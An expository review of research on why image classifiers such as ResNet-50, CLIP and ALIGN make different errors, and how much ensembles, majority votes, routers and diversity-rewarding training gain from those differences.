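Two models would disagree on some images even if every label were correct. The reason could be chance in training, the network's design, the task it trains on or the pictures it learns from. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared these causes by pairing 82 models with the same base model, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They sorted the models by how their training differed from the base model's:

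- Random start: the same network and settings, with new initial weights.
- Hyper-parameters: the same design with other settings, such as a different learning rate.
- Architecture: a different design, trained on the same images and labels.
- Objective: a different training task on ImageNet's images.
- Dataset: pre-training on another, usually much larger, collection.

Most of their comparisons use only the fifty models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that differences in accuracy hardly affect error inconsistency (the share of images that exactly one of two models gets right). The averages below are calculated from their published values.

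| Difference from the base model | Models | Average error inconsistency | Range | Accuracy when combined with the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 1 | 8.5% | – | 77.3% |
| Hyper-parameters | 26 | 9.5% | 8.5–11.3% | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture | 17 | 11.7% | 10.3–14.7% | 77.5–79.7% |
| Objective | 2 | 12.6% | 12.5–12.8% | 77.9–78.4% |
| Dataset | 4 | 18.4% | 12.5–23.0% | 79.7–83.4% |

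The averages rise in the order of the list, but the first row is already high. When the same network is trained twice, exactly one of the two runs is right on 8.5% of the validation set, so each is the only one right on about 4%. For most pairs in Mania and Sra's testbed, the weaker model was the only one right on less than 5%. Chance in training may therefore account for much of the difference between ordinary models. A new design adds about three points on average, and the largest values all belong to CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model trained on another large collection of captioned images.

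### Is it the data or the zero-shot answers?

The last two groups are small, and each of their models differs from the base in several ways. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues gave each model the design and settings that suited its objective and data, so a model with a new dataset usually has a new architecture too. One of the two models in the objective group, DeiT-Tiny, is a vision transformer trained partly on another model's predictions. The other, SimCLR, learned from ImageNet's images without labels, by producing similar vectors for two altered versions of the same image.

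Some individual models also don't follow this order. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, has an error inconsistency of 14.7%, higher than SimCLR's 12.8%. It is also higher than the 12.5% of ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet. Training on more data from the same source evidently does not always produce more unusual errors.

The two most unusual models, ALIGN (23.0% error inconsistency) and the larger of two CLIP versions (21.4%), are also the only zero-shot classifiers in the accuracy range. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested both again with a linear classifier fitted on ImageNet. The fitted versions are much more accurate, so their error inconsistency isn't directly comparable. It is easier to compare the share of images a model gets wrong that ResNet-50 gets right, which can be calculated from the published figures.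 If the errors were independent, this share would be 76.5%, the same as ResNet-50's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of its errors that ResNet-50 gets right |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, new random start | 76.2% | 18% |
| EfficientNet-B3, trained only on ImageNet | 80.9% | 19% |
| ViT-B/16, trained only on ImageNet | 74.6% | 33% |
| CLIP, larger version, zero-shot | 76.6% | 46% |
| CLIP, larger version, fitted classifier | 85.0% | 26% |
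| ALIGN, zero-shot | 75.5% | 49% |
| ALIGN, fitted classifier | 84.7% | 28% |
| Meta Pseudo Labels, pre-trained on JFT | 90.2% | 19% |

Fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features leaves the pre-trained network unchanged, yet it reduced the share of validation images that ResNet-50 gets right and CLIP gets wrong from 10.7% to 3.9%. Much of what makes zero-shot models unusual therefore seems to come from how they assign labels. They haven't learned which of two plausible labels ImageNet uses, whereas ResNet-50 learned this from 1.28 million labeled images.

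Pre-training still makes some difference. The smaller CLIP version with a fitted classifier is 75.7% accurate, close to the base model. Its error inconsistency is 16.9%, twice the value for a new random start and higher than for any of the 17 architectures trained only on ImageNet. But it is only about two points above ViT-B/16, a much smaller gap than the one between the group averages.

### What the models are better at

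When an ensemble averages the class scores of two models that disagree, the more confident model usually determines the answer. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues therefore compared the confidence of paired models on images that only one of the two got right. Two runs of ResNet-50 were about equally confident, whichever was right. When ResNet-50 was paired with the smaller CLIP, the model that was right tended to be more confident.

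CLIP did better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature. When two models differed in architecture, each was also right and more confident than the other on some images, but those images didn't fall into particular groups of classes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that CLIP differs on objects and nature because its training images were collected separately. Their comparison of CLIP with SimCLR supports this. Both learn by bringing matching vectors together, but SimCLR trains on ImageNet's images, and it did better than CLIP on nature. The two models also differ in architecture, and only CLIP uses text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training images.

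The pattern is too weak to help much when combining the models. Giving ResNet-50 more weight on nature and CLIP more weight on man-made objects raised the ensemble's accuracy from 80.42% to 80.45%, a gain of fewer than 15 images.

Simple averaging did much better with dissimilar models. ResNet-50 and zero-shot ALIGN, at 76.5% and 75.5%, reached 83.4% together. An average of class scores is always right when both members are right, so the published figures show where the gain came from:

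- Two runs of ResNet-50 are both right on 72.1% of the images. Their ensemble's 77.3% adds 5.2 points, equal to 61% of the images on which exactly one run is right.
- ResNet-50 and ALIGN are both right on only 64.5%. Their ensemble adds 18.9 points, equal to 82% of the images on which exactly one is right.

The conversion rate (the share of those images that the ensemble also gets right) therefore rises too, from roughly 60% to roughly 80%. The exact rates are slightly lower, because averaging sometimes gives the right answer when both members are wrong, for example when the correct class was a close second for each. This happened on 1.3% of the images that both members got wrong for two runs of ResNet-50, and on 6.8% for a pair trained on different data.

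Adding a much less accurate model can still improve an ensemble. Adding the smaller zero-shot CLIP, which is 63% accurate, to ResNet-50 raised accuracy from about 76% to about 78%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues then started from a BiT network with 82.9% accuracy and added only models with at most 77.4%, choosing those that helped most. The ensemble reached 86.7%. The most useful additions were trained with a different objective or dataset, and often both.

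In their results, ensembling with ResNet-50 raised BiT's accuracy by 1.4 points but EfficientNet-B3's by only 0.1, although EfficientNet-B3 was closer to ResNet-50 in accuracy. Here the difference in training mattered more than the accuracy gap. But the gap mattered more with Meta Pseudo Labels, which is nearly 14 points more accurate than ResNet-50. Ensembling the two gave an accuracy 1.3 points below that of Meta Pseudo Labels alone.

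Models can also disagree more without adding more correct answers. *Rethinking Multi-Branch and Cross-Backbone Fusion for Vehicle Re-Identification under Foundation-Model Pretraining* (2026) compares pairs of networks that search for photographs of the same vehicle. Two networks trained separately on ImageNet labels overlapped less in their top ten results than two networks that learned from the same teacher model. But one of the ImageNet networks found an average of only 0.20 correct photographs per search that its partner missed, compared with 0.72 in the pair with a shared teacher.

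### Do the networks detect different things?

Networks could give different answers even if they all extracted the same information from an image but used it differently. To test whether this explained the differences, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined parts of two networks' vectors and fitted a linear classifier to the result. For instance, they combined a random 25% of the numbers in ResNet-50's vector with 75% of those in CLIP's. The combined vector was never longer than ResNet-50's, so extra length could not explain an improvement.

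The mixtures gave higher accuracy than either complete vector, and the gain was largest for ResNet-50 with CLIP. Each network's vector must therefore contain useful information that a linear classifier can't get from the other's. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues describe the two sets of features as overlapping, with neither containing the other.

They also joined the two full vectors, ranked the entries by how much each differed from the rest, and counted how many were needed for 76% accuracy. Two runs of ResNet-50 needed 2,304 entries on average, pairs with different architectures needed 1,392, and pairs trained on different datasets needed 512. The last figure may exaggerate the difference between the networks, because CLIP, which reaches 75.7% on its own, might simply have a more compact vector.

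The benefit carried over to Pascal VOC, a test in which a picture can contain several of 20 kinds of object. The best pair of networks scored 91.4%, compared with 90.7% for the best single network. Meta Pseudo Labels, the most accurate of the three networks on ImageNet, was not part of the best pairs.

### Training data against architecture

Changing the training data while keeping the architecture fixed, or the reverse, can separate their effects on a model's errors. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues made such comparisons in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), a study of 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. They suspected that networks make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training images but fail elsewhere. For example, a network that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on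 the grass to recognize cows.

If this is right, two networks with different architectures trained on the same images should share more errors than two with the same architecture trained on very different images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50, VGG-16 and a second ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, in which the style of a painting replaces each image's original texture. Networks that cannot use the same shortcuts should also share fewer errors. BagNet-9 processes an image only as a collection of patches nine pixels wide, so its errors should differ from ResNet-50's more than a flexible vision transformer's do.

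The table gives the error consistency (kappa) of each network with an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised images | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, stylised data | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-S), same data | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
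| BagNet-9, same data | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Both predictions hold on all five sets, though two differences are only 0.04. One of these, between VGG-16 and the stylised ResNet-50 on silhouettes, could easily be chance because the set has only 160 images.

The evidence that training data matters more than architecture is weaker than it looks in the table. Stylised training removes a cue, which is a far more drastic change than switching to other photographs. The stylised network was also probably much more accurate than the ordinary one on stylised images, and a gap in accuracy lowers the highest possible kappa. VGG-16 is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, but the vision transformer is a bigger change of architecture, and its kappas are lower than VGG-16's on every set. BagNet-9 shows that architecture can matter a great deal if it prevents the network from using information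 that other networks use.

More recent studies vary these factors separately in larger collections, but they compare networks' vectors instead of their errors. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined which of 22,248 object pictures each of 162 models treats as similar. They split each model's pattern of similarities into 50 components and measured how well these matched components in the other models. Their controlled comparisons gave mostly negative results:

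- Among 64 models trained on ImageNet, architecture had no statistically significant effect on how widely a model's components recurred.
- Pre-training on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet had no effect in twelve models matched by architecture family.
- Seven CLIP models that differed only in their web data had more similar scores than seven randomly chosen models would.

Among ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images for different tasks, components from networks trained to recognise objects or scenes recurred more widely than those from networks trained on simpler visual tasks, such as removing noise.

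Mahner and colleagues' score measures how typical a model is of the whole collection. Two equally typical models may share different components with the others, so data or architecture may still determine which models resemble each other. Similar vectors don't guarantee similar errors. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with six networks, a standard measure of vector similarity did not correlate well with error consistency.

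### Architecture families

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) found clear differences between families of architectures where error consistency had shown few. They take two classes at a time, such as cars and boats, and find the direction that best separates them in each network's vectors. An image's position along that direction measures how strongly the network represents it as a car or a boat. They then correlate these positions between two networks, separately for the images of each class, and average the results over all pairs of classes.

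A high correlation means that the same cars look most like boats to both networks, even if both classify every car correctly. The measure therefore also uses images that neither network gets wrong.

Qian and colleagues applied it to 43 models trained on ImageNet, using 3,200 pictures of objects in eight classes. Models of the same family were much more alike than models of different families. A family usually shares a training recipe and a basic design, so architecture alone doesn't explain the similarity. Training could even matter more than architecture. Nine networks trained on images altered to fool them had an average correlation of 0.69 with each other despite their different architectures, and were much less similar to ordinary networks.

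Why did the two measures give different impressions? Qian and colleagues identify two reasons. One is that unequal accuracy lowers kappa between people and networks, as Klein and colleagues also noted. If the accuracies differ by d, then

kappa ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²).

With a gap of 30 percentage points, the limit is 0.49/1.09 = 0.45.

The high kappa values between networks may also partly reflect how their answers were converted. To compare networks with people, Geirhos and colleagues converted the networks' scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories. On edge drawings, this conversion made the networks choose some categories far too often. If two networks both answer "dog" for most pictures, they will both be right on the dogs and wrong on nearly everything else, so their kappa will be high even if they have little else in common.

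The extra agreement largely disappeared when Qian and colleagues instead fitted new classifiers to the networks' vectors. On the researchers' own pictures, kappa averaged 0.23 between networks and 0.22 between two monkeys, whose answers the researchers decoded from brain recordings.

This also affects the comparison of data with architecture, because its kappas come from the same 16-category method. Stylised training may have changed which categories ResNet-50 predicts too often, as well as what it recognises. The high overlap on ImageNet itself doesn't have this problem, because there the models classify images directly into the 1,000 classes.

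### The training objective

SimCLR has a different training objective from ordinary classifiers, but its errors are not especially unusual. Geirhos and colleagues found that self-supervised networks (those trained without labels) made largely the same errors on sketches as supervised ones. SimCLR was unusually accurate on some distorted images, but supervised networks trained with the same image alterations performed just as well, so the alterations explained SimCLR's advantage.

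Generative models differ more radically from ordinary classifiers, which learn to choose a label, because text-to-image models learn to produce a picture from a description. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three text-to-image models into zero-shot classifiers. For two of these, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added random noise to the test image and had the model remove it once for each class, using the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by the class name. They repeated this with different amounts of noise to score each class, and took the class with the smallest reconstruction error as the answer.

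The models were tested on the same 17 sets of altered images. Shape bias is measured on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. It is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
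| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 phrasings | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, trained on four billion images | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise added in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise added in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Imagen's errors were the closest to people's, but CLIP, which doesn't learn to generate images, was only 0.03 behind and ahead of Parti, which does. The models also differ in size, data, architecture and image resolution, and Jaini and colleagues say that no single factor can explain the differences. Their experiment with ResNet-50 shows that adding noise in training can produce part of the effect without a generative objective. It also shows that a stronger shape bias doesn't always bring errors closer to people's, since the version tested with noise as well had the lowest kappa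 in the table.

On cue conflict images, where shape and texture disagree, ordinary classifiers made errors similar to each other's, while the generative models' errors were closer to people's. Differences in accuracy may explain much of this split. The shape counts as the correct answer on these images, so a ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 21% can be right on at most 21% of them. If people were right on 80%, their kappa with that network could not exceed about 0.12, whichever images it missed. This limit does not apply to a model that chooses shape as often as people do.

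In medical imaging, *MOSAIC* (2026) also finds that the pre-training objective matters somewhat more than architecture. Sharing an objective raised the similarity of pathology models by an average of 0.076 across several measures of vector similarity, and sharing an architecture family raised it by 0.051.

### Do errors become more alike as models improve?

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) offers some evidence that more accurate models share more of their errors. It compares ten architectures trained to classify each pixel in the same hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. The average overlap between two models' misclassified pixels was 0.471, but among the four strongest models it was 0.537. Chance overlap would normally fall as models make fewer errors, so it doesn't explain the increase. Similar accuracy may explain some of it, because two models can share all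 their errors only if they make the same number.

The strongest models did not all share one design. But almost every pixel that all ten models missed belonged to one of two classes, so the result may have more to do with those classes than with better models in general.

In ImageNet results from Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, ResNet-50 correctly classifies only 19% of the images that Meta Pseudo Labels gets wrong. That is about the same share as for a second run of ResNet-50, even though Meta Pseudo Labels learned from a much larger collection of images. But ResNet-50 correctly classifies 28% of the images missed by ALIGN with a fitted classifier, which is also far more accurate than ResNet-50. All these comparisons are with ResNet-50, a relatively weak model, so they can't show whether strong models make similar errors. Wrong labels also add to the overlap, and they account for a larger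 share of a strong model's errors.

Vector comparisons provide little support for a general trend toward similarity among more accurate, larger or newer models. Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between a model's ImageNet accuracy and how widely its components recurred in other models. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that larger and newer models agreed more with 17 others on chest X-rays, but neither size nor newness remained significantly correlated with agreement once the length of the models' vectors was held fixed.

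The evidence is clearer for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random wrong answers. Among another 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, using their measure CAPA. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions.

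Some of those shared answers may be correct and the labels wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues avoided this problem by reviewing the mistakes of two strong ImageNet models. Even so, the first model also made more than half of the second model's confirmed mistakes. No one has reviewed two weak models as carefully, so it isn't known whether that share has risen as models have improved.

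## How much does an ensemble gain when its members make different errors?

Shared errors limit what anyone can gain by combining models, but the gain also depends on how the ensemble settles disagreements. Take an ensemble that averages the class scores of two models. It is right when both members are, on a certain share of the images that exactly one gets right (the conversion rate), and occasionally when both are wrong. Suppose each model gives the correct class a score of 40% and a wrong class 50%, and the two wrong classes are different. Neither wrong class can then average more than 30%, so the correct one wins. This gives

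ensemble accuracy = share both get right + conversion rate × share exactly one gets right + share both miss but the average gets right.

The last term is small, about a quarter of a percentage point for two runs of ResNet-50, and the two examples below omit it. Each example uses a pair of models that are each 76% accurate.

| Pair | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Conversion rate | Ensemble accuracy |
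|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar errors | 70% | 12% | 18% | 0.60 | 77.2% |
| Different errors | 64% | 24% | 12% | 0.75 | 82% |

With a conversion rate of one half, both ensembles would score exactly 76%, since 70 + 6 and 64 + 12 come to the same total. Two models' average accuracy is always the share both get right plus half the share exactly one gets right, so

gain over the average member = (conversion rate − 1/2) × share exactly one gets right.

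Tossing a coin to settle each disagreement would give a conversion rate of one half, so different errors help only if the correct model tends to be more confident. In the example, the second pair disagrees twice as often as the first but gains five times as much because its conversion rate is also higher. ResNet-50 and zero-shot ALIGN, which reached 83.4% together, also had both frequent disagreements and a high conversion rate.

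If one model is better than the other, the ensemble is only worthwhile if it beats the better one, which requires a conversion rate above one half. In the earlier example, only model A is right on 5% of the images and only model B on 9%. Always trusting B would give the right answer on 9 of every 14 of these images, so the ensemble needs a conversion rate above 64% to beat B. For ResNet-50 and Meta Pseudo Labels, the threshold calculated from the published figures is almost 90%, which helps explain why their ensemble did worse than Meta Pseudo Labels alone.

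### How many independent members is an ensemble worth?

For larger ensembles, the classic theory starts with averages of numbers. Suppose N models each estimate the probability that a picture shows a dog. Their errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and any two models' errors have the correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

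With n independent models, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent members,

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten members whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent members. With a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to 10/2.8, or about 3.6. Adding more members of the same kind soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent members can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. A hundred members with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

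For two equally accurate models, kappa equals the correlation between their results when each image is scored as right or wrong. The average kappa among the 66 ImageNet models that Mania and colleagues compared was roughly 0.6, so by this formula all 66 together are equivalent to fewer than two independent models.

That is only a rough guide, because the formula describes errors in estimated probabilities, not right and wrong answers. In *Diversity Creation Methods*, a survey of ensemble theory, Brown, Wyatt and colleagues (2004) trace its use for classifiers to Tumer and Ghosh. In Tumer and Ghosh's version, averaging multiplies a classifier's added error by (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Added error is the error above the minimum that no classifier could avoid, for instance because some images are ambiguous. If each model misses 24% of the images and 10% is unavoidable, ten models with a correlation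 of 0.6 would together still miss about 19%, and ten with a correlation of 0.2 about 14%.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. If all the models overestimate the same class, averaging doesn't remove the shared error. Tumer and Ghosh also assume that a model's errors on different classes are independent, but a model's probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one lowers others. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, point out this conflict and say that its effect on the result was unknown.

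### Why a vote can lose the right answer

In a majority vote, each member names one class and its confidence doesn't count. If 21 classifiers each answer yes-or-no questions wrongly 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 30% of the time. Brown and colleagues call independence an ideal that real classifiers never reach.

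Low correlation doesn't guarantee a good vote either. Kuncheva and Whitaker give an example with 30 objects and three classifiers, each right on 18 (60%).

| Right on the object | Number of objects | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 7 | right |
| First and second only | 7 | right |
| Third and one other | 3 | right |
| Third only | 8 | wrong |
| First only or second only | 5 | wrong |

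The vote is right on 17 of the 30 objects, or 56.7%, which is worse than any single member. Yet the average correlation between the classifiers is slightly negative, at −0.06, which makes them equivalent to 3.4 independent members under the formula. The average doesn't show that the first two classifiers make similar errors and often outvote the third. Kuncheva and Whitaker examined all 563 ways three classifiers can each be right on 18 of 30 objects, and found that the accuracy of the vote ranges from 40% to 90%.

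They also trained 14,700 teams of three classifiers to tell malignant breast tumours from benign ones, and compared ten measures of diversity with each team's gain over its best member. The strongest rank correlation for majority votes was 0.38, and they concluded that the measures had no useful predictive value. However, the gains were small, which made them hard to predict.

For every object in the example, at least one classifier is right, so someone who always knew which one to trust would score 100%. Making the members' errors more varied can raise this ceiling without improving the accuracy of the vote. Brown and colleagues describe a four-level scale, proposed by Sharkey, that separates the two. On the first two levels, the majority is always right. On the third, the majority is sometimes wrong but at least one member is always right, and on the fourth, for some inputs no member is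 right. A single image that every member gets wrong puts an ensemble on the fourth level, so Brown and colleagues suggest counting how many inputs belong to each level.

Even when two models have similar scores, choosing perfectly between their answers can give a much higher score than either model alone. *Corroborative Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models that identify relationships mentioned in a text. Their scores differ by 0.2 points, but each is right on more than 600 examples that the other gets wrong. Picking the right answer whenever either model has it would add 7.3 points to the better score.

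A ten-member ensemble usually misclassifies an image that only one member gets right. In a vote, the correct class loses if any two of the other nine members choose the same wrong class. Averaging probabilities gives the lone member slightly more influence, but even if it is completely certain, it adds only 10 percentage points to the correct class's average. If the other nine all give 50% to the same wrong class, the correct class wins only if they also give it nearly as much. For example, if they give it 40%, the correct class averages 46% and the wrong class 45%.

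An ordinary vote between BiT and the 66 testbed models would therefore recover very few of the 237 images that only BiT got right.

### Images that no ensemble recovered

Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2020) measured this loss in *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC*, using photographs of 200 kinds of bird. They trained five leading methods of the time and grouped the test images by how many methods classified each one correctly. Ensembles correctly classified most images that at least three methods got right, far fewer of those that two got right, and almost none of those that only one got right.

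All the methods misclassified the same 192 of the 5,661 images (3.4%), even though this version of the dataset had corrected labels. Anderson and colleagues sorted these images by the likely cause. Some showed species that people also find hard to tell apart, such as terns, and others showed a bird in a pose that was rare in the training images. In the rest, the labelled bird was not the main subject, or the picture was too poor to show the features that identify it.

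Combining different methods worked much better than repeating one. On the original version of the dataset, the best single method averaged 89.2%. An ensemble of five separately trained copies of it reached 90.0%, but one copy combined with one model from another method reached 94.4%. The size of this gain is doubtful because about 4% of the original labels are wrong, so even a perfect classifier would score only about 96%. Ensembles of different methods also tended to do worse on the corrected labels, although single models did better on them. Anderson and colleagues suspected that label errors had made the methods more complementary, but did not test this.

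### Seventeen models worth about three

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) examined the overlap among 17 newer vision-language models from eight families, including Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo. The models answered questions about images instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. On the largest of the three tests, the average correlation between models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families.

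| | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.3% | 82.9% | 64.3% |
| Vote weighted by accuracy | 86.7% | 85.9% | 64.0% |
| Trained answer selector | 87.4% | 86.5% | 66.5% |
| Ceiling (some model is right) | 95.1% | 94.2% | 83.4% |
| Best model right, majority wrong | 2.5% of questions | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| Independent voters, Bugaud's method | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Independent voters, averaging formula | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

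The last row follows from the published correlations and the formula for n. Bugaud's figures are higher because they come from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how many separate patterns the errors contain. If every pair had the same correlation, this method would give N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ²). Since ρ² is smaller than ρ when ρ is between 0 and 1, the same correlations give more "voters". By both methods, the 17 models provide far less independent evidence than their number suggests.

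The weighted vote clearly beat the best model only on TextVQA, which involves reading text in pictures. On VQAv2, it was right on nearly a third of the questions that the best model missed but some other model got right, which added about 2.2 points. But it lost about 2 points on questions where the majority overruled the best model's correct answer, which cancelled most of the gain. On GQA, it did slightly worse than the best model. Part of the ceiling is luck, especially on VQAv2, where a third of the questions have yes-or-no answers and one of 17 models will often be right even when most of them are wrong.

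Bugaud attributes the lost answers to large model families, since five of the 17 models belong to Qwen2.5-VL. Giving each family one vote recovered 18% to 26% of the answers lost when the majority overruled the best model. But it also gave weak families more influence, and it scored 86.6% overall on VQAv2, slightly below the weighted vote. Reducing the weight of large families without making all families equal beat the weighted vote in all three tests, but by at most 0.3 points.

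Families explain only part of the overlap in errors. Errors have a correlation of 0.53 even between families, so by the averaging formula, eight models from different families are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, about the same as all 17. Bugaud's results fit this estimate. An ensemble of the best model from each of the eight families scored 86.6% on VQAv2, almost matching the full group. On TextVQA, the smaller ensemble scored 0.7 points lower than the full group, so near-copies can still improve an ensemble.

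The trained answer selector did best. For each question, it estimates which of the leading candidate answers is right, based on the number, variety and past accuracy of the models that gave each one. Unlike a vote, it can choose a minority answer. However, it must be trained on labelled examples. It also still fell short of the ceiling, by 7.7 points on VQAv2 and 16.9 points on GQA.

### Adding CLIP to an ordinary classifier

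A more direct way to get different errors is to combine models that learned from different data. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) averages the class probabilities of three models: a standard classifier trained on the dataset, zero-shot CLIP, and a linear classifier fitted to CLIP's image vectors. Its main purpose is to detect pictures that belong to none of the known classes, but the same average also classifies the others.

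The three members have different weaknesses. Wrong labels in the training set can't affect zero-shot CLIP, but it does poorly on unfamiliar material such as close-ups of textures. A standard classifier can learn such material from examples, but wrong labels make it less accurate. The fitted CLIP classifier also learns from the labels, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found it less sensitive to mistakes in them. The two CLIP members can share image vectors, which saves computation but probably makes their errors more alike.

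The average also requires the models' confidences to be on a comparable scale. The similarities that zero-shot CLIP computes between an image and the class descriptions often differ very little, so the method multiplies them by 100, a factor set during CLIP's training, before turning them into probabilities. A lead of 0.05 in similarity then makes one class about 150 times as probable as another. Without the multiplication, it would be only 1.05 times as probable, and CLIP would have almost no influence on the ensemble's answer.

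Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report that their method detects unknown classes better than earlier methods, including those that rely on CLIP alone. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had already combined a standard classifier, ResNet-50, with zero-shot CLIP in 2021, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues were not aware of any such earlier work.

### Choosing one model for each image

A system can also use a router to choose one model for each image instead of combining the models' answers. A perfect router would reach the ceiling by choosing a correct model for every image that at least one member gets right. But choosing a correct model is often as hard as classifying the image.

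Current routers solve an easier problem. In *MLLM-Routed Heterogeneous Ensembles for Robust Cross-Dataset Image Classification*, Perkins, Squires and colleagues (2026) mixed four datasets, which covered everyday objects, facial expressions, satellite images and medical scans, and picked the most accurate classifier for each. A multimodal language model, Gemma-4-12B, then identified the type of each image and sent it to the matching classifier. If the type was unclear, it used the classifier with the best overall accuracy.

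The averages below are calculated from the published accuracy on each of the four datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 89.7% |
| Majority vote | 90.5% |
| Language-model router | 91.0% |
| Small network trained as a router | 91.2% |
| Perfect recognition of the dataset | 91.4% |

The paper's overall figures are slightly different and place the trained router above perfect recognition, which doesn't fit its results for the separate datasets. By either set of figures, routing was a little better than voting. The largest gain over the best single model was on medical scans, where the language-model router scored 96.7% and the single model scored 92.5%.

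Choosing a model by dataset, even if every dataset is recognised correctly, has a much lower accuracy ceiling than choosing the best model for each image, because it sends all satellite pictures to the same classifier even when another would have been right. This approach would help little in choosing between ImageNet models unless one was clearly better on a recognisable group of images. The earlier attempt to give CLIP more weight on man-made objects and ResNet-50 more weight on nature gained almost nothing.

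Routing can save computing time because only the chosen classifier has to run. The small trained router recognised the dataset 99.5% of the time and adds little computation. A language model with 12 billion parameters probably takes more computation to run than all the classifiers together, but engineers can extend it to another kind of picture by changing its instructions instead of retraining it.

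Bugaud's results on VQAv2 also suggest how much could be gained from a perfect router, which would pick the right model for each question. Voting closed about 5% of the gap between the best single model and a perfect router. Choosing between the vote and the best model for each question accounted for another 31%. The remaining 64% would require picking the right model from all 17.

### Should engineers train models to disagree?

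If different errors are useful, it seems natural to reward models for disagreeing while they train. Brown and colleagues describe the result behind this idea, the ambiguity decomposition. For estimates of a number,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average.

Suppose the true value is 10 and two models estimate 8 and 14. Their squared errors average 10. The ensemble's estimate is their mean, 11, and their squared distances from it average 9. The ensemble's squared error is the difference between these two averages, 1. A wider spread increases the amount subtracted, but it can also increase the members' own errors. Brown and colleagues found no equally simple rule for ensembles that vote on classes.

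In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this trade-off on 574 deep ensembles. The neural networks in a deep ensemble usually share a design and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. The researchers added a term to the training objective that either rewarded or penalised disagreement between the networks. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. Penalising disagreement did no harm in 74% of the large-network ensembles they tested.

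The effect was similar on ImageNet. An ensemble of three ordinary ResNet-18 networks scored 71.5%. A moderate reward for disagreement lowered the score to 71.1%, and a strong one lowered it to 70.2%. A mild penalty for disagreement left the score almost unchanged, at 71.4%.

Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to the reward's effect on images that large networks already classify correctly. If three networks all assign the correct class a probability of 98%, they can hardly disagree unless at least one becomes less confident or changes its answer. The researchers found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the images on which the reward had increased disagreement most. The reward can't be limited to errors, because nobody knows in advance which test images the networks will miss. Small networks give fewer confident, correct answers, so the reward can spoil fewer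 of them.

Two further experiments support this explanation. Large networks that estimated numbers instead of choosing classes could benefit from the reward, since one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Training classifiers to be less confident also made the reward less harmful.

Ensemble members can disagree more without being less accurate. Abe and colleagues also combined existing networks of different designs but similar performance, and these mixed ensembles were usually slightly better than ensembles of a single design. But choosing more accurate members helped much more, even though the most accurate networks made very similar predictions.

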